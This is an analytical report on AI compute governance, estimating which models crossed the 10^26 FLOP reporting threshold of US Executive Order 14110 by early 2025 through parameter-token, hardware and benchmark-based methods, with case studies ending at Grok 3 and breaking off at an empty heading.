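# Which AI models crossed the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold by early 2025

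## What the 10^26 threshold covered and how training compute is estimated

Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or addition, and the usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A model's training compute is the total number of operations in its training run. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

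By early 2025, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only publicly known model clearly above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates that Grok 3's training used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A few models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, are uncertain because their developers published too little for outsiders to tell whether they crossed the threshold. Most leading models of the time were below it. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are between 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 40% of the threshold.

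The order required companies to inform only the government, so there is no published register of reported models. Outsiders have to rely on developers' statements, news about hardware and estimates of varying quality. The reliability of any list of models above the threshold depends mostly on those estimates.

### What companies had to report, and when

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to put the reporting duty in place. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". They had to keep the government informed of any current or planned training of such models and how they protected that training from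 attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), how they guarded the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance on such tests, the results had to include any tests the company had run on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

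A dual-use foundation model, under section 3(k), is a broadly trained and broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. No company could check that definition with a calculator. Section 4.2(b) therefore supplied a number. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and in the meantime the duty applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. (The same clause set separate lines for biological models and for computing clusters.)

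*The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the disclosure requirements apply only to dual-use foundation models, while the numerical threshold covers any kind of model. The firm thought the drafters probably assumed that every model above the threshold was a dual-use foundation model.

The tense of "was trained" matters more for counting. Read alone, the phrase covers only finished models, but a duty to report planned training would be meaningless if it began only after the training ended. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) interpret the order as requiring companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models that cross the threshold. Companies can do this because they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. Heim and Koessler note that a leading model can need tens of thousands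 of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies plan the total compute carefully.

On that reading, a run could be reportable before it finished and long before anyone outside the company heard of it. If a developer planned a large run in the summer of 2024, started it in the autumn and released the model the following February, the government should have known about it half a year before the public did. A run that was planned, reported and then abandoned would never appear in a list of released models. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), reported that no publicly available model yet met California's proposed version of the threshold, which also required a cost of at least $100 million, but that some companies had probably started to build one that would.

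The count uses two dates because developers trained some models at least partly while Biden's order was in force but released them only after it ended. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025, removing the basis for the reporting duty. The second date, 31 March 2025, takes in those later releases. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both came out in February 2025. The number of released models clearly above the threshold was therefore zero on the January date and one on the March date, although that model was trained largely while the order was in force.

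### Why 10^26

The number came with little public justification. According to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, a Biden administration official said at a briefing before the executive order's release that the threshold was meant to miss then-current models and probably catch the next generation of leading ones. Scharre attended the briefing and relayed the remark to Henshall (2023), who reported it in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. Scharre also thought that experts did not know how to define a model dangerous enough to deserve the requirements, and he called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI from the same period, called the threshold arbitrary.

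Even if the threshold was arbitrary, it matches the official's description. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable public model in late 2023, took about a fifth of 10^26 operations. Its predecessor, GPT-3, took 3.14 × 10^23, which Morrison Foerster calculated was about 318 times below the threshold. GPT-4 therefore used more than sixty times as much compute as GPT-3, and a further fivefold increase would be enough to trigger a report. Henshall also cited Epoch AI's finding that training compute had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. Extending that trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a reportable model around the middle of 2024.

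The threshold also excluded developers without large budgets. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million in chip rental, or $104 million with an allowance for bugs and failures. He thought that very few American companies had spent that much on one run. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would cost a tenth as much. Heim and Koessler consider this link between compute and cost an advantage of such thresholds because it spares small developers, but they recommend using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

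A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, whom Henshall also interviewed, warned that companies might seek the same performance with less compute to avoid sharing trade secrets with the government. Heim and Koessler are less worried because, with a given training method, using less compute also produces a weaker model, though this argument weakens as methods improve. People counting models from outside can't rely on an estimate slightly under 10^26 to show that a model stayed below the threshold, because errors in the estimate are much larger than its distance from the threshold.

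### Estimating from parameters and tokens

When the developer discloses enough, the best way to find a model's training compute is to count the arithmetic. A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text, which the developer cuts into words or pieces of words called tokens. For every token the computer runs a forward pass, which produces the prediction and takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then runs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass. Two operations plus four makes six, hence the rule:

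training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Text repeated during training counts each time. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. A model's total parameter count can therefore be a very poor guide to its training compute. If only 100 billion of the trillion parameters were active, the model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

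Epoch AI used a more detailed version of this count to estimate that the original transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, took about 7 × 10^18 operations to train. The threshold is about 14 million times higher.

The rule is an approximation, and Epoch AI warns that details of a model's design can make it inaccurate. Epoch AI still prefers it to a hardware-based estimate whenever both are possible, because it needs fewer assumptions. It is also unclear whether the total should include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The main problem is that the rule requires two numbers that most leading American developers had stopped publishing by 2024.

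### Estimating from hardware

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The threshold is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise operations per second. The Associated Press story confused the two, describing the order's threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed no computer could have come near.

The standard chip for large training runs in 2024 was Nvidia's H100. Its rated top speed is 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, gives it. Call it 10^15. A single H100 at full speed would need more than three thousand years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers use tens of thousands at once. No large run keeps its chips at full speed, however. They wait for data from memory and for results from one another, and the share of the top speed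 that a run really achieves is its utilisation. The formula is then:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with 20,000 such chips would need nearly five months.

Utilisation is the one factor of the four that outsiders almost always have to guess, but its range is narrow. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. In the example, 30% would move the crossing date from day 29 to day 39, and 50% would move it to day 23. Older measurements collected by Epoch AI vary a little more, from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model.

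The peak speed can be off by a factor of two, though it looks like the safest of the four numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and operations count the same in either format. Clark's cost figure is based on 8-bit training at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, which works out to about 35 million chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost twice as much. Nvidia's datasheet can cause a second error, because it advertises speeds that rely on sparsity, a shortcut that generally does not help in training. Morrison Foerster made this error and credited the H100 with 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format, double the usable rate.

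Outsiders usually know least about how long training took. A company may announce a cluster of 100,000 chips without saying how many weeks the final run took, whether the run used the whole cluster from the first day, or how much of the time went to experiments and other models. A hardware estimate is strong when the developer has disclosed both the chips used and the training time. It is weaker when only the cluster's size is public, because that shows only how much compute the company could have used.

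### Estimating from test scores

Neither method works for many models. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-4o without disclosing its parameter count, its token count or the hardware used. In such cases Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which infers a model's compute by comparing its scores on standard tests (benchmarks) with those of models whose compute is known.

To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute, Epoch AI first collects scores on many tests for models whose compute is known. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's score on that test, and takes the median of these estimates over all available tests. Training methods improve every year, so newer models score higher with the same compute. To limit this distortion, Epoch AI fits its curves only to models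 at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

To see how well this works, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and tried to recover it from their scores. These are four of the results:

| Model held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
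| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls such estimates fairly speculative. An error of this size is tolerable for ranking models that span several powers of ten in compute, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model crossed 10^26 FLOP, since many leading models fall between a third and two thirds of that threshold.

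The method is probably less accurate near the threshold. The largest model in the published test used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so an estimate around 10^26 extends the curves beyond the range in which Epoch AI checked them. The curves are also S-shaped, so near the top a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. The method also tends to overestimate newer models, because it counts gains from better training methods as gains from more training. Epoch AI declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

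### Confidence labels and verdicts

Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by how uncertain they are. Each label stands for a 90% interval: "Confident" means within a factor of about 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels most estimates "high-precision" or "low-precision" and gives no intervals for these labels.

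Applied mechanically, the intervals would establish little about which models crossed the threshold. Even a Confident estimate must exceed 3 × 10^26 for its whole interval to lie above the threshold, or be under about 3.3 × 10^25 for its whole interval to lie below. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would count as above. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25, would narrowly miss counting as below. But the labels are broad, and the evidence varies within each one. Epoch AI says there is little room for error when a developer has published the figures for its run, so a factor of 3 would be far too wide in those cases.

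So the verdict on each model has to take the kind of evidence into account as well as the number. There are four possible verdicts:

- Above: even the low end of the plausible range exceeds 10^26.
- Probably above: the best estimate exceeds 10^26, but the plausible range reaches below it.
- Undetermined: credible estimates fall on both sides, or the developer disclosed so little that no estimate carries much weight.
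- Below: the best estimate is under 10^26, and the model could have crossed the line only if that estimate were wrong by more than the usual error of the method behind it.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from test scores, and both estimates fall below 10^26 FLOP. The GPT-4o estimate is 3.8 × 10^25, which would have to be too low by a factor of 2.6 for the model to have crossed the threshold. That is more than the average error, a factor of 2.2, and nothing else suggests a training run of that size. The GPT-4.5 estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, which would have to be too low by a factor of only 1.6, within the average error.

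## Llama 3.1 405B and the GPT-4 generation: the leading models of 2023 and 2024

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the best-documented large model of its time. It used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in training, a little over a third of the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 2 probably used no more. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained later and never released, used more but probably also stayed below the threshold.

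| Model | Developer and date | Estimate (FLOP) | Source of the estimate | Epoch AI's label | Error needed to reach 10^26 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports on hardware and training time | Low-precision | 4.8 times | Below |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision | 2.6 times | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens | High-precision | 2.6 times | Below |
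| Grok 2 | xAI, August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | xAI's comparisons with other models | High-precision | 3.3 times | Below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta, previewed April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Published parameters, approximate tokens | High-precision | 1.9 times | Below |

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published both numbers that the standard formula needs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's Llama Team gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter works on every token, so there is no doubt about which parameters to count:

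6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta states that it trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times what its largest Llama 2 model used. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The hardware figures give a similar total. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion operations a second per chip during pretraining, or 38% to 43% of the chip's top speed. At 400 trillion, the chip-hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 operations. Some of those hours were lost to interruptions. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and Meta says only that more than 90% of the time went to useful training. Taking off 10% leaves 4.0 × 10^25, within about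 5% of the first calculation.

Both sets of numbers come from Meta, so the check could not expose a deliberate misstatement, but it does make a large undisclosed stage of training unlikely. After pretraining, Meta put the model through six rounds of post-training, and the paper gives no compute total for them. But the model card describes the chip-hours it reports as the total time needed to train the model, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 80 million chip-hours.

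Meta had enough chips to train Llama 3.1 405B to the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The actual run used 30.84 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 chips, equivalent to about 78 days with all of them running. The same chips would have reached the threshold in nearly seven months, and the full cluster of about 24,000 would have needed between four and five.

Meta chose Llama 3.1 405B's training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in advance. Its researchers trained small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, found the best model size for each budget and extrapolated the trend to the full budget. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to the final design. As Heim and Koessler would expect, Meta could have worked out before training began that the run would not cross the 10^26 threshold.

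### GPT-4

OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count, token count or training hardware. Epoch AI estimated the hardware and the length of the run from second-hand reports. Its database table *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and gives a 90% interval for training compute from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that interval is less than half the threshold.

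The same table labels the estimate "Speculative". If the estimate were too low by the factor of 31 associated with that label, GPT-4 would have used more than 6 × 10^26 operations. The narrower interval is the better guide because Epoch AI calculated it for GPT-4 specifically, while the factor of 31 applies to every estimate with that label.

A rough calculation also supports the narrower interval. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third of an H100's peak. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would take about eleven weeks to reach 2.1 × 10^25 operations and just over a year to reach 10^26. GPT-4 was below the threshold, even though the evidence about its training is second-hand.

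### GPT-4o

The compute estimates for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are almost identical, but Epoch AI had only test scores from which to estimate GPT-4o's compute. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports nearly the same scores for the two models. GPT-4o gets 88.7% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and Llama 3.1 405B gets 88.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores are 53.6% and 51.1%. A method that infers compute from scores will therefore give similar estimates for both. GPT-4o could have crossed the threshold only if OpenAI used far more compute than Meta to reach about the same results.

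OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo, the previous version, which suggests that GPT-4o is a smaller model. Developers often train small models on much more text than would be optimal for the training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta did this with its smaller Llama 3 models. If OpenAI did the same, GPT-4o used more training compute than its benchmark scores suggest, and an estimate based on those scores could be too low.

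Epoch AI's validation test gives some evidence against this worry. The method overestimated the compute of Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though that model was trained on about 250 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. The amount of text needed also makes it less likely that GPT-4o reached 10^26 FLOP. If it had 100 billion active parameters, it would have needed more than ten times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B processed.

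The method's estimates can be off by a factor of 2.6, so the conclusion that GPT-4o fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold is much less certain than the same conclusion for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Grok 2

xAI did not publish a compute figure for Grok 2, but it made two useful comparisons. It said that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4, and that its successor, Grok 3, used about 15 times as much as Grok 2. Epoch AI combined these statements with an estimate of Grok 3's compute from its hardware, and arrived at 2.96 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2. It labels the figure "Confident", and the factor of three that goes with that label puts the top of the range at about 8.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

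Grok 2 was below the 10^26 threshold. Comparing it with GPT-4 gives only an uncertain minimum for its training compute, but comparing it with Grok 3 is more useful for setting a maximum. xAI claimed that Grok 3 used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, so if Grok 2 had used 10^26 operations, Grok 3 would have used about 1.5 × 10^27. That would have taken its 100,000 H100s about fourteen months at 40% utilisation, yet xAI released Grok 3 only six months after Grok 2. The company may have exaggerated the multiple, but if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is right, the true multiple would have to be under five for Grok 2 to have crossed the threshold.

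### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's next attempt at a very large model was Llama 4 Behemoth. The public figures come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), a blog post of 5 April 2025, when the model was still training. Behemoth has a mixture-of-experts design with nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for any one token. Meta put the training data for the Llama 4 models at more than 30 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives:

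6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Someone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get about 3.6 × 10^26 and wrongly place Behemoth far above the threshold.

The token count in this estimate is uncertain. Meta said its overall data mixture had "more than 30 trillion" tokens, but Behemoth may have processed a different number. The model would have crossed the threshold at about 58 trillion tokens. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* (July 2025) that they believed Behemoth had "required substantially more tokens" than the 15 trillion of Llama 3.1 405B. They put the difference at "3-4x order of magnitude", which must mean three to four times, since three or four orders of magnitude would be impossibly large. That would be 45 to 60 trillion tokens, or between 7.8 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

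The hardware figures don't show whether the training run reached 10^26 FLOP, because Meta never said how long it took. Meta used 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations a second each, a rate that reaches 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 48 days and 10^26 in 93. It also described large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining, without saying how much compute that took.

Epoch AI labels its estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP high-precision but also preliminary, because the model was still in training. Patel and colleagues' remark is a loosely worded belief about what the model needed, and most of the range it implies is also below 10^26. The verdict is that the model was below the threshold, but this is the least certain of the five verdicts.

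Patel and colleagues blame several technical decisions for the problems in Behemoth's training run. For example, Meta changed how the model assigned tokens to its experts partway through training, and it switched from public web data to the output of its own web crawler, which the team struggled to clean. Meta first delayed the release to June 2025. By May, the expected date was "fall or later" and senior executives were frustrated with the team, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). In July, sources told The New York Times that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up its new Superintelligence Lab (BusinessGhana, *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, reprinted from TechCrunch).

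Understanding AI notes that Meta released no language models for a year after Llama 4. Its next was Muse Spark, in April 2026, which Fortune (2026) reported was the first from the new lab. Meta used Behemoth mainly as a teacher, training the smaller Llama 4 Maverick partly to imitate its outputs. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, so its own training would take only about 3 × 10^24 operations even with 30 trillion tokens.

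Meta never released Behemoth, so an error in the model's compute estimate would not change the count of released models above the threshold. It could matter for the reporting requirement, which also covered planned training runs.

### How many models a threshold of 10^25 would have caught

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, up from four a year earlier. GPT-4 was the first, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

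A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered many developers beyond the few best-known laboratories. Epoch AI's list includes Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection AI, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nemotron-4 340B, from the chip maker Nvidia, at 1.8 × 10^25. It also includes models from France's Mistral AI, Saudi Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Zhipu AI. A US reporting duty might not have reached all the foreign developers, so probably fewer than 24 models would have been reportable. Even this threshold would have missed some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024 and which is not on the list.

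The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also have had uncertain cases. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 22 more models that it believed were below that threshold, but it could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

No pre-2025 model on the list has an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The largest estimate is 5.0 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models are lower. Kumar and Manning also give zero models above 10^26 for 2024, but this is not independent evidence, because they set the size of the year's largest model to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26.

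### The order's first year

Between October 2023 and October 2024, the reporting duty probably did not apply to any leading publicly available model. If developers had anything to report under the general threshold, it was most likely about models they were still training or planning.

Models crossed the threshold later than past growth suggested. The training compute of the largest models had been doubling every six months, and at that pace it would have risen from GPT-4's level in March 2023 to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, released that month, used only 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4.

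Models improved considerably without triggering a report, because their training used far less compute than the threshold. In tests that Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1% on GPQA and 73.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 41.4% and 64.5% for a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

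## Grok 3: the first publicly known model above the threshold

xAI's Grok 3 crossed 10^26 FLOP while the order was still in force, probably in October 2024 and almost certainly by early December. xAI finished pretraining the model in early January 2025 and released it on 17 February, four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the figure high-precision. A separate calculation from the hardware gives at least 1.8 × 10^26 under cautious assumptions. The verdict is that Grok 3 was above the threshold.

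### What Epoch AI's estimate rests on

At launch, xAI had disclosed no parameter counts, training data or training methods for Grok 3, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Its training compute therefore can't be calculated with the formula based on parameters and tokens. Epoch AI estimated it from the available hardware, the training time and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

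The label "high-precision" therefore calls for some caution. Epoch AI used the same kind of evidence to analyze Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, and in that analysis it called xAI's public statements "often vague" and warned of significant uncertainty. But the Grok 3 estimate would have to be 4.6 times too high for the model to have stayed below the threshold. Even if it were too high by a factor of 3, the margin Epoch AI attaches to its "Confident" estimates, the training compute would still be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

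Epoch AI does not seem to have raised the figure much since. In a 2026 summary of its findings, it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Test scores add little evidence about how much compute Grok 3's training used. In xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), Grok 3 scores 75.4% on the GPQA science questions with its reasoning mode off, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o. A much larger training run could explain that gap, but the smaller Grok 3 mini also beat GPT-4o, with 66.2%, as did DeepSeek-V3, which scored 59.1% after training with less than a tenth of the threshold compute. Better training methods therefore account for some of the improvement.

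Outsiders may be able to check Grok 3's training compute more reliably if xAI publishes the model's weights. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would do this in about six months, and confirmed the plan in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page lists the weights as closed. The weights would show the model's parameter count, but outsiders would also need to know how many tokens xAI trained it on.

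### The Colossus timeline

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, a data centre in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, puts the start of construction in April 2024. By 11 August the site had about 25,000 H100 chips. Over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September, Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 was online, 122 days after work began, as Fortune (2024) reported.

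The chips could be "online" without all working together. Industry experts doubted that xAI had the electricity or networking skill to run so many at once. Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* cites people with knowledge of the matter who said that xAI first ran all 100,000 at the same time in late September. The company was supplementing its power supply with natural gas turbines.

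On 28 October, NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, described how the network performed "while training the extremely large Grok model". NVIDIA did not specify the version, but xAI had released Grok 2 in August, so this was almost certainly Grok 3. On 23 December, xAI (2024) said that Grok 3 was "currently training". According to Teslarati's summary of the launch livestream in February, the company said that pretraining had ended in early January. Musk had also announced the end of pretraining in a post on X.

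xAI was meanwhile expanding the cluster to 200,000 chips, and many accounts of Grok 3 use that number. TechBriefly, for example, reports that xAI trained the model on about 200,000 chips, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives the same figure. Most of the second 100,000 arrived too late to have done much of the pretraining.

xAI said the expansion took 92 days. Adding 92 days to the start of September gives early December, but that assumes xAI began the second phase as soon as it had finished the first. The announcements point to a later date. NVIDIA wrote on 28 October that the doubling was in progress, and xAI wrote on 23 December that it would happen "soon". If the 92 days had started by 28 October, they ended by 28 January. The full 200,000 chips were therefore probably ready at some point between 23 December and 28 January, although xAI may have switched on some of the new ones earlier. Epoch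 AI's timeline first shows all of them, 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s, on 17 February.

Even on the earliest of those dates, the new chips would have been available for only about two weeks before pretraining ended. Another 100,000 chips running at 40% utilisation from 23 December to 5 January would have added about 4 × 10^25 operations, whereas assuming 200,000 chips for the whole run would double the total. xAI's launch post also implies that pretraining on the full cluster was still to come, since it says the company was "preparing to train even larger models" on it.

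The extra chips may have mattered more for post-training. xAI said it had used reinforcement learning "at an unprecedented scale" to teach Grok 3 to reason, and that the model was still in training when it launched. Any such training would raise the total compute above the pretraining figures.

### Low, central and high totals

The estimates below apply the hardware formula to 100,000 H100s and end pretraining on 5 January 2025, as a stand-in for "early January". They differ in start date and utilisation:

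- The low case starts on 28 October, when NVIDIA described the training as already under way.
- The central case starts on 25 September, roughly when xAI first had all 100,000 chips running together.
- The high case starts on 2 September, when Musk said the cluster was online.

| Case | Days of pretraining | Utilisation | Total with 16-bit numbers (FLOP) | Total with 8-bit numbers (FLOP) | Crossing date with 16-bit numbers |
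|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69 | 30% | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 6 December 2024 |
| Central | 102 | 40% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 | 24 October 2024 |
| High | 125 | 50% | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 25 September 2024 |

All six totals are at least 10^26 FLOP. The 8-bit totals use the H100's peak 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second. These totals are probably too high, since the central one is well above Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 and the high one is more than double it.

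Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 falls between the central and high 16-bit cases. To perform that many operations between 2 September and 5 January, 100,000 H100s would need an average utilisation of 43%. If they started on 25 September, they would need 53%, slightly more than large runs usually achieve. The hardware evidence fits a somewhat lower figure at least as well, unless post-training accounts for the difference.

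The total falls below the threshold only if several pessimistic assumptions hold at once. In the low case, utilisation would have to be under 17%. Alternatively, if xAI used only half the cluster (50,000 chips) for Grok 3, started on 28 October and ran at 30% utilisation, the total would be 8.8 × 10^25. But NVIDIA's announcement shows that training had begun before that date, and each extra week at that rate adds almost 10^25 operations. Starting two weeks earlier would bring even this run above 10^26.

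*Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) gives another figure, 200 million chip-hours. It comes from Wikipedia, so it deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the other figures. It would mean 83 days of training on 100,000 chips, and 2.8 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

### The comparison with Grok 2

xAI also compared Grok 3's compute with that of Grok 2, but its staff gave more than one multiple. Musk's post on X said that pretraining was "now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2", as quoted by Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch, xAI researchers put the multiple at 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

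The higher multiple, 15, may describe the hardware rather than the training run. Buntz reported the same two numbers as a comparison between Colossus and xAI's previous supercomputer, and said Musk favoured 15. In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok 3*, a rather novelistic account of the launch, an engineer recalls that xAI could barely keep 8,000 chips running for Grok 2, and Musk puts the effective number at 6,500. Colossus had about 15 times as many. However, Musk had earlier put the number for Grok 2 at 20,000, which would make the ratio only five. Ten is the safer multiple for compute, because Musk applied it specifically to pretraining.

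Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 by 15 gives 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly its estimate for Grok 3. This agreement isn't independent evidence for the Grok 3 estimate, because Epoch AI derived the Grok 2 figure partly from it. GPT-4 is a more independent starting point. xAI said that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten times Grok 2's compute would therefore be more than 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about twice the threshold.

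This method is weaker than the hardware calculation because the low end of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and ten times that is just short of 10^26. If the comparison with Grok 2 were the only evidence, Grok 3 would be listed as "probably above" the threshold.

### When the run crossed the threshold

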